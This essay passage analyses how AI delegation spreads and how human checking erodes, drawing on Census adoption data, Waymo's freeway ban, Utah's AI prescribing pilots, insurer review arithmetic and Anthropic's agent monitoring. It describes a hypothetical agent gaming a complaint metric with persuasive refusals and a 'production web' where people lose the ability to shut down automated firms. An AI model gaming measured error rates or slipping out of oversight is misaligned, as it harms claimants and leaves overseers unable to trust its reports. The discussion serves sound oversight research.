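Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*. It then jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, not only in producing goods or services. By early October 2026 it was 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two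 weeks*, a page of Census data from the consultancy Kent Applied. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated recent averages of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 24% for firms with fewer than 50. Later figures may not be comparable, because an executive order has since led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.

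A firm that reports using AI may use very little of it. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI use was much more common among their firms than in the Census sample, at 69%, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three.

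### Fast and slow sectors

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of ten important tasks in their occupation they used AI for. Use was highest in business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. Some of that work concerns care or safety, where Bick and colleagues think worries about liability may hold people back. They call adoption "widespread but shallow" because in most occupations fewer than half of workers use AI. *The Emerging AI ’Révolution Tranquille’ in America* (2025) found a similar pattern among firms, with information technology and professional services ahead and construction behind.

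Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than researchers had predicted from the content of their jobs. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technical skills and face rules on compliance and data privacy, whereas people with more autonomy can just start using it. This puts the benefits office among the slow cases for now. But if staff are waiting for permission, one decision by the ministry could quickly move every office in the country from no use to daily use.

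Health care shows why the type of use matters. Medicine is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of caution, yet 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October 2026, slightly more than the average for all businesses. Both can be true if the AI mostly transcribes notes and doctors still make the diagnoses.

### Output and productivity

So far, the AI boom has raised American output mainly through construction and share prices. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the boom's effect on GDP, the value of everything a country produces. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that three quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which do not count towards GDP, so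 it raised GDP by about 0.3%. Adding the effect of higher share prices brings the total to about 0.6%.

Furman stresses that these estimates come from a single model. They cover the effects of building AI and investing in it, but not any gain from using it. Furman believes that AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find small effects, and think the recent rise in US productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

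Others read the same period differently. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that the United States had entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. On a J-curve, productivity stays flat or dips while firms pay for new tools and reorganise, then climbs as the investment pays off. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that American executives report gains, but that the measured gains are smaller than the ones they perceive.

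Weak productivity figures can't yet show whether AI will have a large effect, because we would expect them both early in a J-curve and if AI never did very much. Nobody in 1900 could have predicted the future of electric factories from productivity statistics either.

### Whether agents can remove the speed limits

AI agents may be able to do some of the work of redesigning the organizations that adopt them, which electric motors could not do for factories. An agent could write the program that connects it to the benefits office's thirty-year-old database. It could search ten years of decided claims for unwritten practices, draft new procedures and answer the staff's questions about them. Because an agent can use ordinary office software much as a clerk does, the office may not have to change much before it starts using one. If so, the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide to how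 long adoption will take.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to Alexander, that many of the limits lie outside the technology, also applies here. A better agent does not make a legislature meet sooner, and societies are unlikely to let AI systems learn by running large numbers of experiments on people. They also note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI often speeds up steps that were not causing the delay. If claims take six weeks because landlords are slow to confirm leases, an agent that reads a file in seconds won't help much. In competitive fields such as law, both sides may use the time they save to produce more arguments. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise productivity and class it as a technology that also helps people invent other things, but they note that absorbing revolutionary technologies has historically been "a protracted process".

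This reply is more convincing about some limits than others. Agents will probably make it cheaper to fit a product to a particular office and quicker for staff to learn it. Legal limits can last longer, but only while people keep them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external", but the "should" is a recommendation that a government could ignore. A ministry under pressure to cut waiting times might drop the rule that an official must sign every refusal.

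New firms could also avoid much of the delay. A lender that builds its business around agents has no old procedures to replace, just as a manufacturer building a new factory could leave out the belts. If such firms take customers from established banks, AI could spread through lending even if no established bank learns to use it well.

For now, the figures on business adoption fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better. The share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, which is fast but not explosive. Agents are changing work much more quickly at a few firms such as Anthropic, and it isn't yet clear how unusual those firms are.

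### What slow spread leaves undecided

If AI does spread slowly, institutions will have more time to adapt, which strengthens the absorption view. Courts can hear the first cases about wrongful refusals before most offices have bought an agent. Auditors can learn what to look for, and a ministry can study another country's mistakes before it adopts AI itself. If the change took three years, there would be little time for any of this.

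But slow adoption does not determine how far AI will eventually spread. Electricity changed factories little for decades, then transformed them almost completely. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends only on how far AI eventually spreads, and AI's low share of work hours in 2026 is poor evidence about that.

Slow change can also be harder to notice than a sudden failure. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators had a dramatic failure on a known date to respond to, and they introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading.

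Suppose instead that the benefits office lets its agent decide another 3% of all claims each year. No single year seems like a turning point. After twenty years the agent decides 60% of claims, most of the original officials have retired, and their successors never worked there when people decided every claim. If the office had made the same change in one year, forty experienced assessors would have known what they were losing, and some would have objected. The Census Bureau's question would not detect the gradual change either, because an office that used AI in the first year would give the same answer in the twentieth.

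## How markets, liability and regulation limit delegation

Slow adoption gives people time to correct mistakes, but they also need a motive to do so. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the mistakes themselves provide this motive, so they call the risks of handing over whole processes to AI "a natural check against ceding too much control".

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent approve refunds, and the agent starts paying customers for goods they never sent back. The shop notices the loss and traces it to the agent. The manager then caps the agent's refunds at £50 and sends larger ones to an employee. If the manager does nothing, the shop keeps losing money, and rivals with better-controlled agents can undercut it. When a mistake hurts someone other than the shop, such as a customer, that person can sue, and a regulator can fine the shop or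 take away its licence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe cases in which this might fail. A company could be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would not make up for the harm it had done. For example, an agent that controlled almost every consumer device might destroy data on a catastrophic scale before its maker lost any customers. The argument addresses only one of the disputed questions, whether people can control individual deployments of AI.

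### Steamboats

Narayanan and Kapoor write that firms in several American industries, including garment making, meatpacking, mining and steamboats, once competed by cutting safety. They say this happened because customers and workers could not judge how safe a firm was, and because firms did not pay for the harm they caused. In their account, this competition ended once regulation made firms bear that cost.

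Steamboats roughly fit this account. Passengers on the Mississippi liked fast boats, and captains could gain speed by running the boiler at a higher pressure, but passengers could not tell whether the boiler plates had worn thin. In 1838, after many fatal explosions, Congress required inspections and made a burst boiler evidence of negligence in court, so that in principle owners would pay for explosions. But the inspections were weak, and boilers went on exploding. In 1852 Congress added pressure tests for boilers, licences for pilots and engineers, and federal inspectors. Explosions became much rarer, although one on the overcrowded Sultana killed more than 1,100 people in 1865.

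The threat of lawsuits was not enough to make steamboats safe. Safety improved when inspectors could stop a dangerous boat from leaving the dock, about forty years after steamboats first reached the Mississippi. That delay is a reason to doubt that a similar check on AI would work quickly.

### The Flash Crash

Financial regulators moved much faster after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Investigators at the two federal market regulators focused on an automated program that was selling a large number of futures contracts, which are agreements to trade at a set price on a later date. The program paced its sales by trading volume and ignored the price. When high-frequency traders' computers began passing the contracts rapidly among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold even faster.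 Researchers still dispute how much the program contributed to the crash.

About five weeks later, regulators approved new circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes. People could then look for the cause, and traders could withdraw orders that made no sense.

The circuit breakers show that a successful check can restore some human control without reducing delegation. Computers still decided what to buy and sell, and no regulator tried to bring back the human traders they had replaced. But people gained a better way to interrupt trading, which may be the right kind of control in a market with thousands of trades a second.

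### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of the check applying to AI. In 2025 they compared four companies and found that the safer ones did better commercially. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber later sold the unit. General Motors' Cruise expanded aggressively. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Cruise's driverless taxis off the road and said the company had misrepresented how safe they were (Dnistran, 2023, *California Suspends GM’s Cruise Robotaxis Citing Safety Risks*). According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise lost its permits to run a driverless service and to test without a human operator. General Motors stopped funding the service about a year later. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, became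 the market leader. Narayanan and Kapoor left open how Tesla's aggressive approach would affect the company.

They believe safety helped cause these results. Four companies are too few to show that this holds generally, and Waymo also had a long head start and the backing of Google's parent company. Cruise is stronger evidence because a regulator took away its permits, so it could no longer operate without drivers.

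Waymo's record in 2026 is a harder test, because Waymo is regarded as the safe company. Waymo reports that through June its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But the human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo has had repeated trouble this year.

In May, SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had withdrawn its taxis from freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami because they needed to handle construction zones better. A day earlier, Waymo had suspended all service in four southern cities during extreme weather, after some cars drove into flooded areas. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones,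 and resumed freeway service later in the year. Potter adds that on 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo must prove that the cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also halted freeway rides in other states, where the order did not apply. Soon afterwards, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over how they handle closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

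Much of this supports the absorption view. California acted within a week, the incident on Highway 101 had injured nobody, and Waymo went further than the order required. But the same kind of fault had come back after Waymo tried to fix it, and this may not be the only example. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes a federal investigation into whether a 2025 software recall stopped Waymo cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, though more driving and closer attention could account for some of them.

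Passengers put little pressure on Waymo. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported that the company completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, between the June recall report and the November ban. It was Waymo's busiest month there. The passengers may have been reasonable, given Waymo's injury record on ordinary streets. Still, regulators seem to have constrained Waymo more than Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on market forces would suggest.

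Regulators also had to adapt the rules to driverless cars. Police normally ticket the driver, but these cars have none, so new California rules let police cite the company instead (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). Federal rules also require operators of driverless cars to report even minor crashes. By contrast, NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, estimates that about a third of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Driverless cars' mistakes are unusually visible partly because governments have made companies disclose them.

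### Social media feeds

The algorithms that choose posts for a social media feed are also a kind of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that markets and regulation have been a poor check on them. Critics blame these algorithms for many social ills, and the companies have arguably given safety too little attention. When TikTok became popular with a feed built around recommendations, competitors came under pressure to copy it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that market forces arguably failed to align the companies' revenue with the public good, and that regulators were slow to act.

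They give two reasons for the difference between feeds and cars. First, when a driverless car hits someone, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and the company's reputation suffers at once. If a teenager becomes depressed after two years of heavy scrolling, it is very hard to say what the feed contributed, and researchers still disagree about the effects of feeds in general. Second, societies have had more than a century to develop expectations about transport safety. In the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility either.

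A car that drives into a construction zone has failed, whereas a feed that keeps someone scrolling until two in the morning is working as its operator intended and also earns the operator more from advertising. This difference matters more for the erosion view than the previous one. Some governments have intervened, but Australia began to bar children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms only in December 2025, almost twenty years after Facebook launched its feed.

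### When mistakes lead to better control

The check works best when people can see the harm soon, trace it to the system, and make whoever delegated the task pay for it. The cases differ a good deal on these points.

| Case | Is the harm visible? | How soon? | Can people trace it? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats before 1852 | Yes, once a boiler bursts | Immediately, but too late for the passengers | Usually | Mostly passengers and crew |
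| Flash Crash | Yes | Within minutes | Partly, after months of investigation | Investors, including some who used automated trading |
| Driverless taxis | Yes; operators must report crashes | Usually within days | Usually | The operator as well as the victims |
| Social media feeds | People dispute it | Over years | With great difficulty | Mostly users and their families |
| Wrongful refusals at the benefits office | Rarely | After weeks, if the claimant appeals | Only if someone examines the file | Mostly the claimant |

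Governments can change some of these answers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention inspections, liability, and labels showing customers how safe a product is. A legislature could require an independent audit each month of a random sample of the benefits office's refusals, and make the office pay compensation for every wrongful one. Wrongful refusals would then cost the office money, much as double payments already do. But the legislature would have to suspect a problem before most of the evidence existed, and care about claimants who may have little political influence.

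An institution that reacts mainly to conspicuous accidents can restrict a fairly safe technology while neglecting a more harmful one. Narayanan and Kapoor note that nuclear power provoked a backlash in many countries, which many people think severely limited its potential.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah regulators are trying to build doctors' checks into a new use of AI from the start. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) describes a pilot that began in October. An AI from Nolla Health may prescribe acne treatments to patients who have not seen a doctor, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

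The contract, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months and makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and running the service. The company's terms of service may not exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from what the AI produces. So the state has addressed in advance who pays for such harm, and a bad reaction to a cream is fairly easy to notice and trace. Other mistakes are harder to find, because a patient whose rash was never acne may stop using the cream, see a doctor and never tell the company.

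On the absorption view, delegation should proceed this way. The AI starts with a minor condition and a few treatments, and must do well under close supervision before it works more independently. Doctors spend their time where the risk of error is greatest. After the 500th patient, they still monitor the system, and the company still has to pay for harm. If the pilot goes badly, the state can let the agreement lapse and rely on Utah's doctors, who will still know how to treat acne.

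On the erosion view, the most important feature of the schedule is that good performance reduces human involvement and nothing in the three stages increases it again. If the service reaches 10,000 patients, a doctor will have approved prescriptions in advance for only 1% of them. The next company can then cite the service's results when it asks for permission to treat something more serious.

The numbers give both sides something to argue about. If doctors find no serious error in a group of patients, a common statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true error rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of patients:

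- after 100 patients, 3/100 = 3%
- after 500 patients, 3/500 = 0.6%

A serious error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 serious errors among 10,000 patients. The rate could be that high even if the doctors had caught every error in the first 500 patients and later patients were similar. This may be acceptable for mild acne treatments, and the weekly samples should gradually narrow the uncertainty, but 500 patients would be far too few for drugs that can kill.

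Utah has already expanded what AI may do in medicine. In January 2026, the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Under the safeguards that health-law scholar Michelle Mello discussed in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors would review renewals for the first 250 patients as they happened and for the next 1,000 afterwards. Nine months later, another company's AI could start a treatment, and doctors would approve its decisions in advance for only 100 patients. Utah was probably less careless than this comparison suggests, because Doctronic's list of 191 drugs includes psychiatric medicines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and these can do much more damage than an acne cream.

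Doctors' objections have also influenced how Utah delegates to AI, but have not stopped it from delegating more. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, the board asked the state to suspend the agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied by defending the safeguards but promised to involve the board more in vetting and oversight. A note from the law firm Hooper Lundy describes the incidents reported in the Doctronic pilot as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. The state later approved more pilots.

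### Systems that pass the test

People who hold the erosion view can accept nearly all of this evidence. They reply that the check stops only unreliable systems. If Waymo proves that its cars can handle construction zones, California will presumably let them back on the freeways, with good reason. Nothing in the process limits how much driving people eventually hand over.

Once a system makes fewer mistakes than people, the same pressures can favour more delegation. If the benefits agent wrongly refuses 1% of claims and experienced officials wrongly refuse 4%, auditors will ask why the office still lets officials decide. A patient might sue a hospital for relying on a doctor when an AI would have caught the tumour. A good record also makes it harder to justify paying people to review the system's work.

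Narayanan and Kapoor can partly answer this by pointing to the risks of automating whole processes. An agent that checks payslips reliably may not be reliable enough to run the whole office. On their account, there will always be some larger task that AI cannot yet do safely without people. That may well be true for a long time, but it is a forecast about how reliable AI will become. If it is wrong, the risk of automating larger tasks will not limit delegation on its own.

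The check also works only when someone can make the organisation that delegated pay for the harm. When the port in the forty-year country replaced its dockers, no ship sank and no customer sued. The country lost workers who could have gone on strike over the postponed election, but the port never paid for that loss, and no investigator could have traced it to a faulty machine. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentrated power and would not leave such a problem to the market. But a government would have to prevent it without an accident to prompt action, and perhaps against its own interests.

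## Why organisations stop checking what AI does

If an organisation supervises an AI agent to catch its mistakes, it has less reason to do so as the agent makes fewer of them. At some point the checks cost more than the mistakes they prevent, and a manager who then ends them may be doing the job properly.

### When a review stops paying for itself

A travel insurer might use an AI agent to settle small claims for lost luggage and missed trains, with an employee able to review each decision before it goes out. If a review costs r, a missed mistake costs L, and the agent gets a fraction p of claims wrong, each review prevents an average loss of p × L. Reviewing therefore saves money only while the error rate p is above r/L.

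As an invented example, suppose that reviewing a claim handled by an AI agent costs an insurer $4, mostly for the employee's time, and a missed mistake costs $400. Reviews then save money only if the agent gets more than 1% of claims wrong (4/400). At an error rate of 5%, each review prevents $20 of losses on average. Once the rate falls to 0.2%, a review prevents only 80 cents of losses, and the insurer will probably stop doing them.

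But the insurer, like the benefits office, doesn't pay for every wrongful refusal. Suppose it bears only $100 of the average loss from a mistake, a quarter of the total. It then stops reviewing when the error rate falls to 4/100 = 4%.

| Agent's error rate | Loss that a $4 review prevents | Insurer that bears the whole loss | Insurer that bears a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 | Reviews | Reviews, because it saves $5 |
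| 3% | $12 | Reviews | Stops, because it would save only $3 |
| 0.2% | $0.80 | Stops | Stops, because it would save only $0.20 |

At 3%, reviews would still be worth far more than they cost, but mostly to customers. If the insurer were also liable for its customers' losses, the threshold would fall from 4% back to 1%.

Liability gives the insurer no reason to keep reviews going at 0.2%, and on cost grounds it shouldn't, since spending $4 to prevent 80 cents of harm is a waste. Proponents of the erosion view object that this calculation leaves out other benefits of human review. The reviewers knew what ordinary claims looked like, and they might have noticed if the insurer had quietly told the agent to be stingier.

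The calculation also assumes that a review catches every mistake. If reviewers catch only half, a review is worth half as much, and the insurer that bears the whole loss stops reviewing when the error rate falls to 2% instead of 1%. Organisations therefore drop poor reviews sooner than good ones.

A further assumption is that mistakes are independent, meaning that one wrong decision doesn't make another more likely. Software mistakes often aren't independent. An agent with an error rate of 0.2% might get one claim in 500 wrong at random, or it might get every claim right for 499 days and then, after a faulty update, get every claim wrong on the 500th. At 1,000 claims a day, the mistakes cost the insurer $400,000 over the 500 days in both cases, and reviewing every claim would cost $2 million.

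Checking every fiftieth claim would cost $40,000. If the agent's mistakes were scattered, these spot checks would catch one in 50, saving about $8,000. But on the day of the faulty update, prompt spot checks would expose the problem within 50 claims, after at most $20,000 of damage. An insurer can therefore have good reason to check a sample of claims instead of all of them.

### What competitors do to a careful firm

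Suppose an AI agent costs $1 per claim and gets 3% of claims wrong, and insurers bear a quarter of each loss. An insurer that reviews every claim spends $5 per claim. A rival that reviews none spends $4, made up of $1 on the agent and $3 on mistakes, and its customers lose another $9. Including customers' losses, the total is $5 per claim for the careful insurer and $13 for its rival. But the careful insurer has to charge higher premiums, and it takes until the next morning to answer a claim, while its rival takes a minute. Customers can't easily tell what the extra money buys until they make a claim.

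Better agents widen the gap. At an error rate of 0.2%, the rival's costs fall to $1.20 per claim, while the careful insurer still spends $5.

In *What failure looks like*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave an early account of where such pressures could lead. He thought machine learning would make people much better at getting what they can measure, and that this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". For instance, police forces might reduce reported crime without preventing crime. People would really grow richer for a while, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether things were going well. Christiano thought the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system takes its makers by surprise, was probably wrong.

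Christiano's argument adds a problem with p, the error rate. The insurer doesn't know the true rate, only the rate it can measure, perhaps from successful complaints. If it rewards the agent for reducing complaints, the agent may learn to write refusals so persuasive that hardly anyone appeals. Measured errors then fall below 1% while true errors stay at 3%, and the insurer stops reviewing because of a number that the agent has made meaningless. Nobody at the insurer has to intend this. (The essay's second part concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which the erosion view doesn't require.)

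*TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023), extends the argument from one firm to an economy. In its story of a "production web", companies buy software that advises managers, and the managers soon let it do most of their work. Other versions of the software take over engineering and then nearly every other job. Companies that insist on keeping people go out of business because they can't match their rivals' prices. The automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until together they need nothing from anyone else. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the companies for basic necessities and can't safely shut them down.

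Critch and Russell place this story among harms for which nobody in particular is responsible. In their version, the customers become automated too. A traveller whose claim was wrongly refused might complain to a newspaper, but an automated freight company that buys from an automated mine has no reason to object to anything except price and quality.

The production web is a hypothetical scenario that depends on several conditions. Agents have to become so reliable in almost every kind of work that reviewing them costs more than it saves. Too few customers must prefer dealing with people to keep the old companies in business. Governments must not intervene, perhaps because they are also competing with one another. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute at least the first condition, since they expect wholly automated businesses to make costly mistakes. The insurer's arithmetic suggests only that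 competition will end many reviews, not that companies will have no people left.

### Approving, interrupting and watching

The best measurements of how people stop checking come from programming. Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on the user's computer. In early 2026, users had to approve each action unless they turned on automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, and others from customers' own software, where they could see only single actions. Claude classified the interactions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations.

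People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions.

According to the researchers, beginners approve each step in advance and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the study can't rule out other explanations. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, or may give it harder tasks that need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also points out that even experienced users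 intervene in fewer than 10% of steps.

In the wider traffic, people took some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The lower involvement in complex tasks is awkward, but those tasks also have the most steps, and approving every one soon becomes impractical.

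Anthropic concluded that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, and that it matters more whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. This conclusion suits Anthropic's commercial interests, since it sells the agent. The company later published an experiment that supports the conclusion.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users were approving 97% of permission requests. The company also hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check that can block an agent's actions stopped 937 (89%) of the same commands.

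Testers refused only six of the commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%. If a person adds only that much, few firms will keep paying for one. At the travel insurer's prices, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes is worth employing only if the agent gets more than 7.4% of claims wrong.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so professionals guarding their own data might do better. The testers' attention also faded as they handled more requests, a problem closely related to automation bias. Still, real sessions showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users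 chose their own settings, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

People were much more careful when they had something substantial to judge. Users who rejected only 3% of permission requests rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. In a separate study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. This is good evidence for the absorption view's claim that people can control single deployments without approving everything, because a programmer who often rejects plans steers the work more than one who routinely approves permission requests.

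On 14 August, Anthropic made the automated check the default on most of its subscription plans. Until then, programmers had given up approvals gradually and by choice. Now even people who had never considered the question would start new sessions without them. Users can undo the change with a keystroke, and Anthropic still advises them to review risky changes to important systems themselves. But people tend to keep defaults, and a single supplier had decided how closely a great many organisations would watch their agents.

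Programming work is also unusually easy to check, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. An insurer that wants to know whether a refusal was right may have to investigate the claim again. The autonomy study suggests that the move from approving to monitoring may be slower or look different where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

### Code and research at Anthropic

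Few organisations have handed over as much work to AI as Anthropic, which has published figures on its delegation. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In its stock-market listing papers, filed in October and amended on 2 November, the company put the September figure above 90%. The code added per engineer each day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average, as Europa Press reported in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

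The second figure matters more for checking than the first, which headlines such as LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) emphasised. Who types the code is less important than who decides what to build and who checks it. An engineer who spent half an hour a day in 2024 reading colleagues' changes would need 22.5 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed.

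Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with the code. The company now uses an automated reviewer to check proposed changes before they are merged. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chatbot site. Skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the tool can catch some errors that people don't, but most of the bugs would still have got through.

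In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and used Claude to rate each kind of task on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" is the level just below the top, where the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people supervise. More than 90% of the work was rated at least collaborative, and no task reached the top level.

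An AI model's ratings of its own share of the work deserve some caution, and outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to the company. It disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Anthropic has said that it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk staff's.

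Oversight of the agents is mostly automatic. In August, a monitoring system checked more than a billion actions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. Another system checks finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week. According to IT之家, the roughly 50 that the system ranks highest go to people.

So a person reads roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000. That could be good oversight if the ranking is good, since 50 serious cases are worth more of a person's time than 50,000 trivial ones. But people see only the transcripts that the software ranks highly. If it fails to detect some kind of fault, they won't see that fault, however carefully they read. Checking a small random sample as well would help, for the same reason that spot checks would help the travel insurer.

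Competition is one reason Anthropic continues to develop AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. On this reading, Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. This is the careful insurer's problem on a much larger scale. A company raising money has reasons to tell investors that it can't hold back, so the filing is better evidence of how Anthropic sees its position than of what would happen if it slowed down.

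The company does say it intends to stop short of letting Claude design and build new generations of models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. In the amended filing, it told investors that it did not expect to be able to do this safely and was considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in charge. It also warned that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might notice a sharp acceleration only after the fact, Europa Press reported.

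### Why taking work back costs more than handing it over

Suppose the travel insurer has stopped reviewing claims, and a year later the agent's error rate rises to 1.3%. That is above the 1% at which reviews used to be worth their cost, but the insurer has let its ten reviewers go, and recruiting and training replacements would cost $200,000. If it handles 100,000 claims a year and wants to recover that money within a year, it has to add $2 to the cost of each review. Reviews are then worth their cost only above an error rate of (4 + 2)/400 = 1.5%, so the insurer doesn't resume them, even though it would have kept the reviewers at 1.3% if it still employed them.

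The threshold rises further when an organisation rebuilds its processes around AI. While people reviewed claims, the agent had to produce a file that a person could read. Once the reviews stop, the insurer may drop the summaries, let the agent use thousands of data points that no employee could weigh, and promise customers an answer in a minute. To restore the reviews, it would then need new software as well as new staff, and it would have to break its promise to customers.

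Organisations may also stop training people before AI is ready to replace them. An insurer that expects to end reviews in two years has little reason to spend one year training a reviewer, and a student who expects the same will choose another career. The companies that Anthropic interviewed for its *Working with AI* report described less hiring and few layoffs. With fewer new hires, the number of trained people falls as staff retire, even if those who stay keep their skills.

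People who remain can lose touch with the work too. One employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A third missed the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other, which Claude now does faster. Newcomers also learn things that nobody has written down through such favours, so an organisation that wanted its old way of working back would have to rebuild these habits as well as reassign the tasks. The company chose these few remarks, so they can't show how common the experience is.

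Firms sometimes take work back from AI. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new AI voice bot was handling calls. The bank staff's union disputed this, saying call volumes were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had not properly assessed whether it needed the jobs, and told the employees they could stay.

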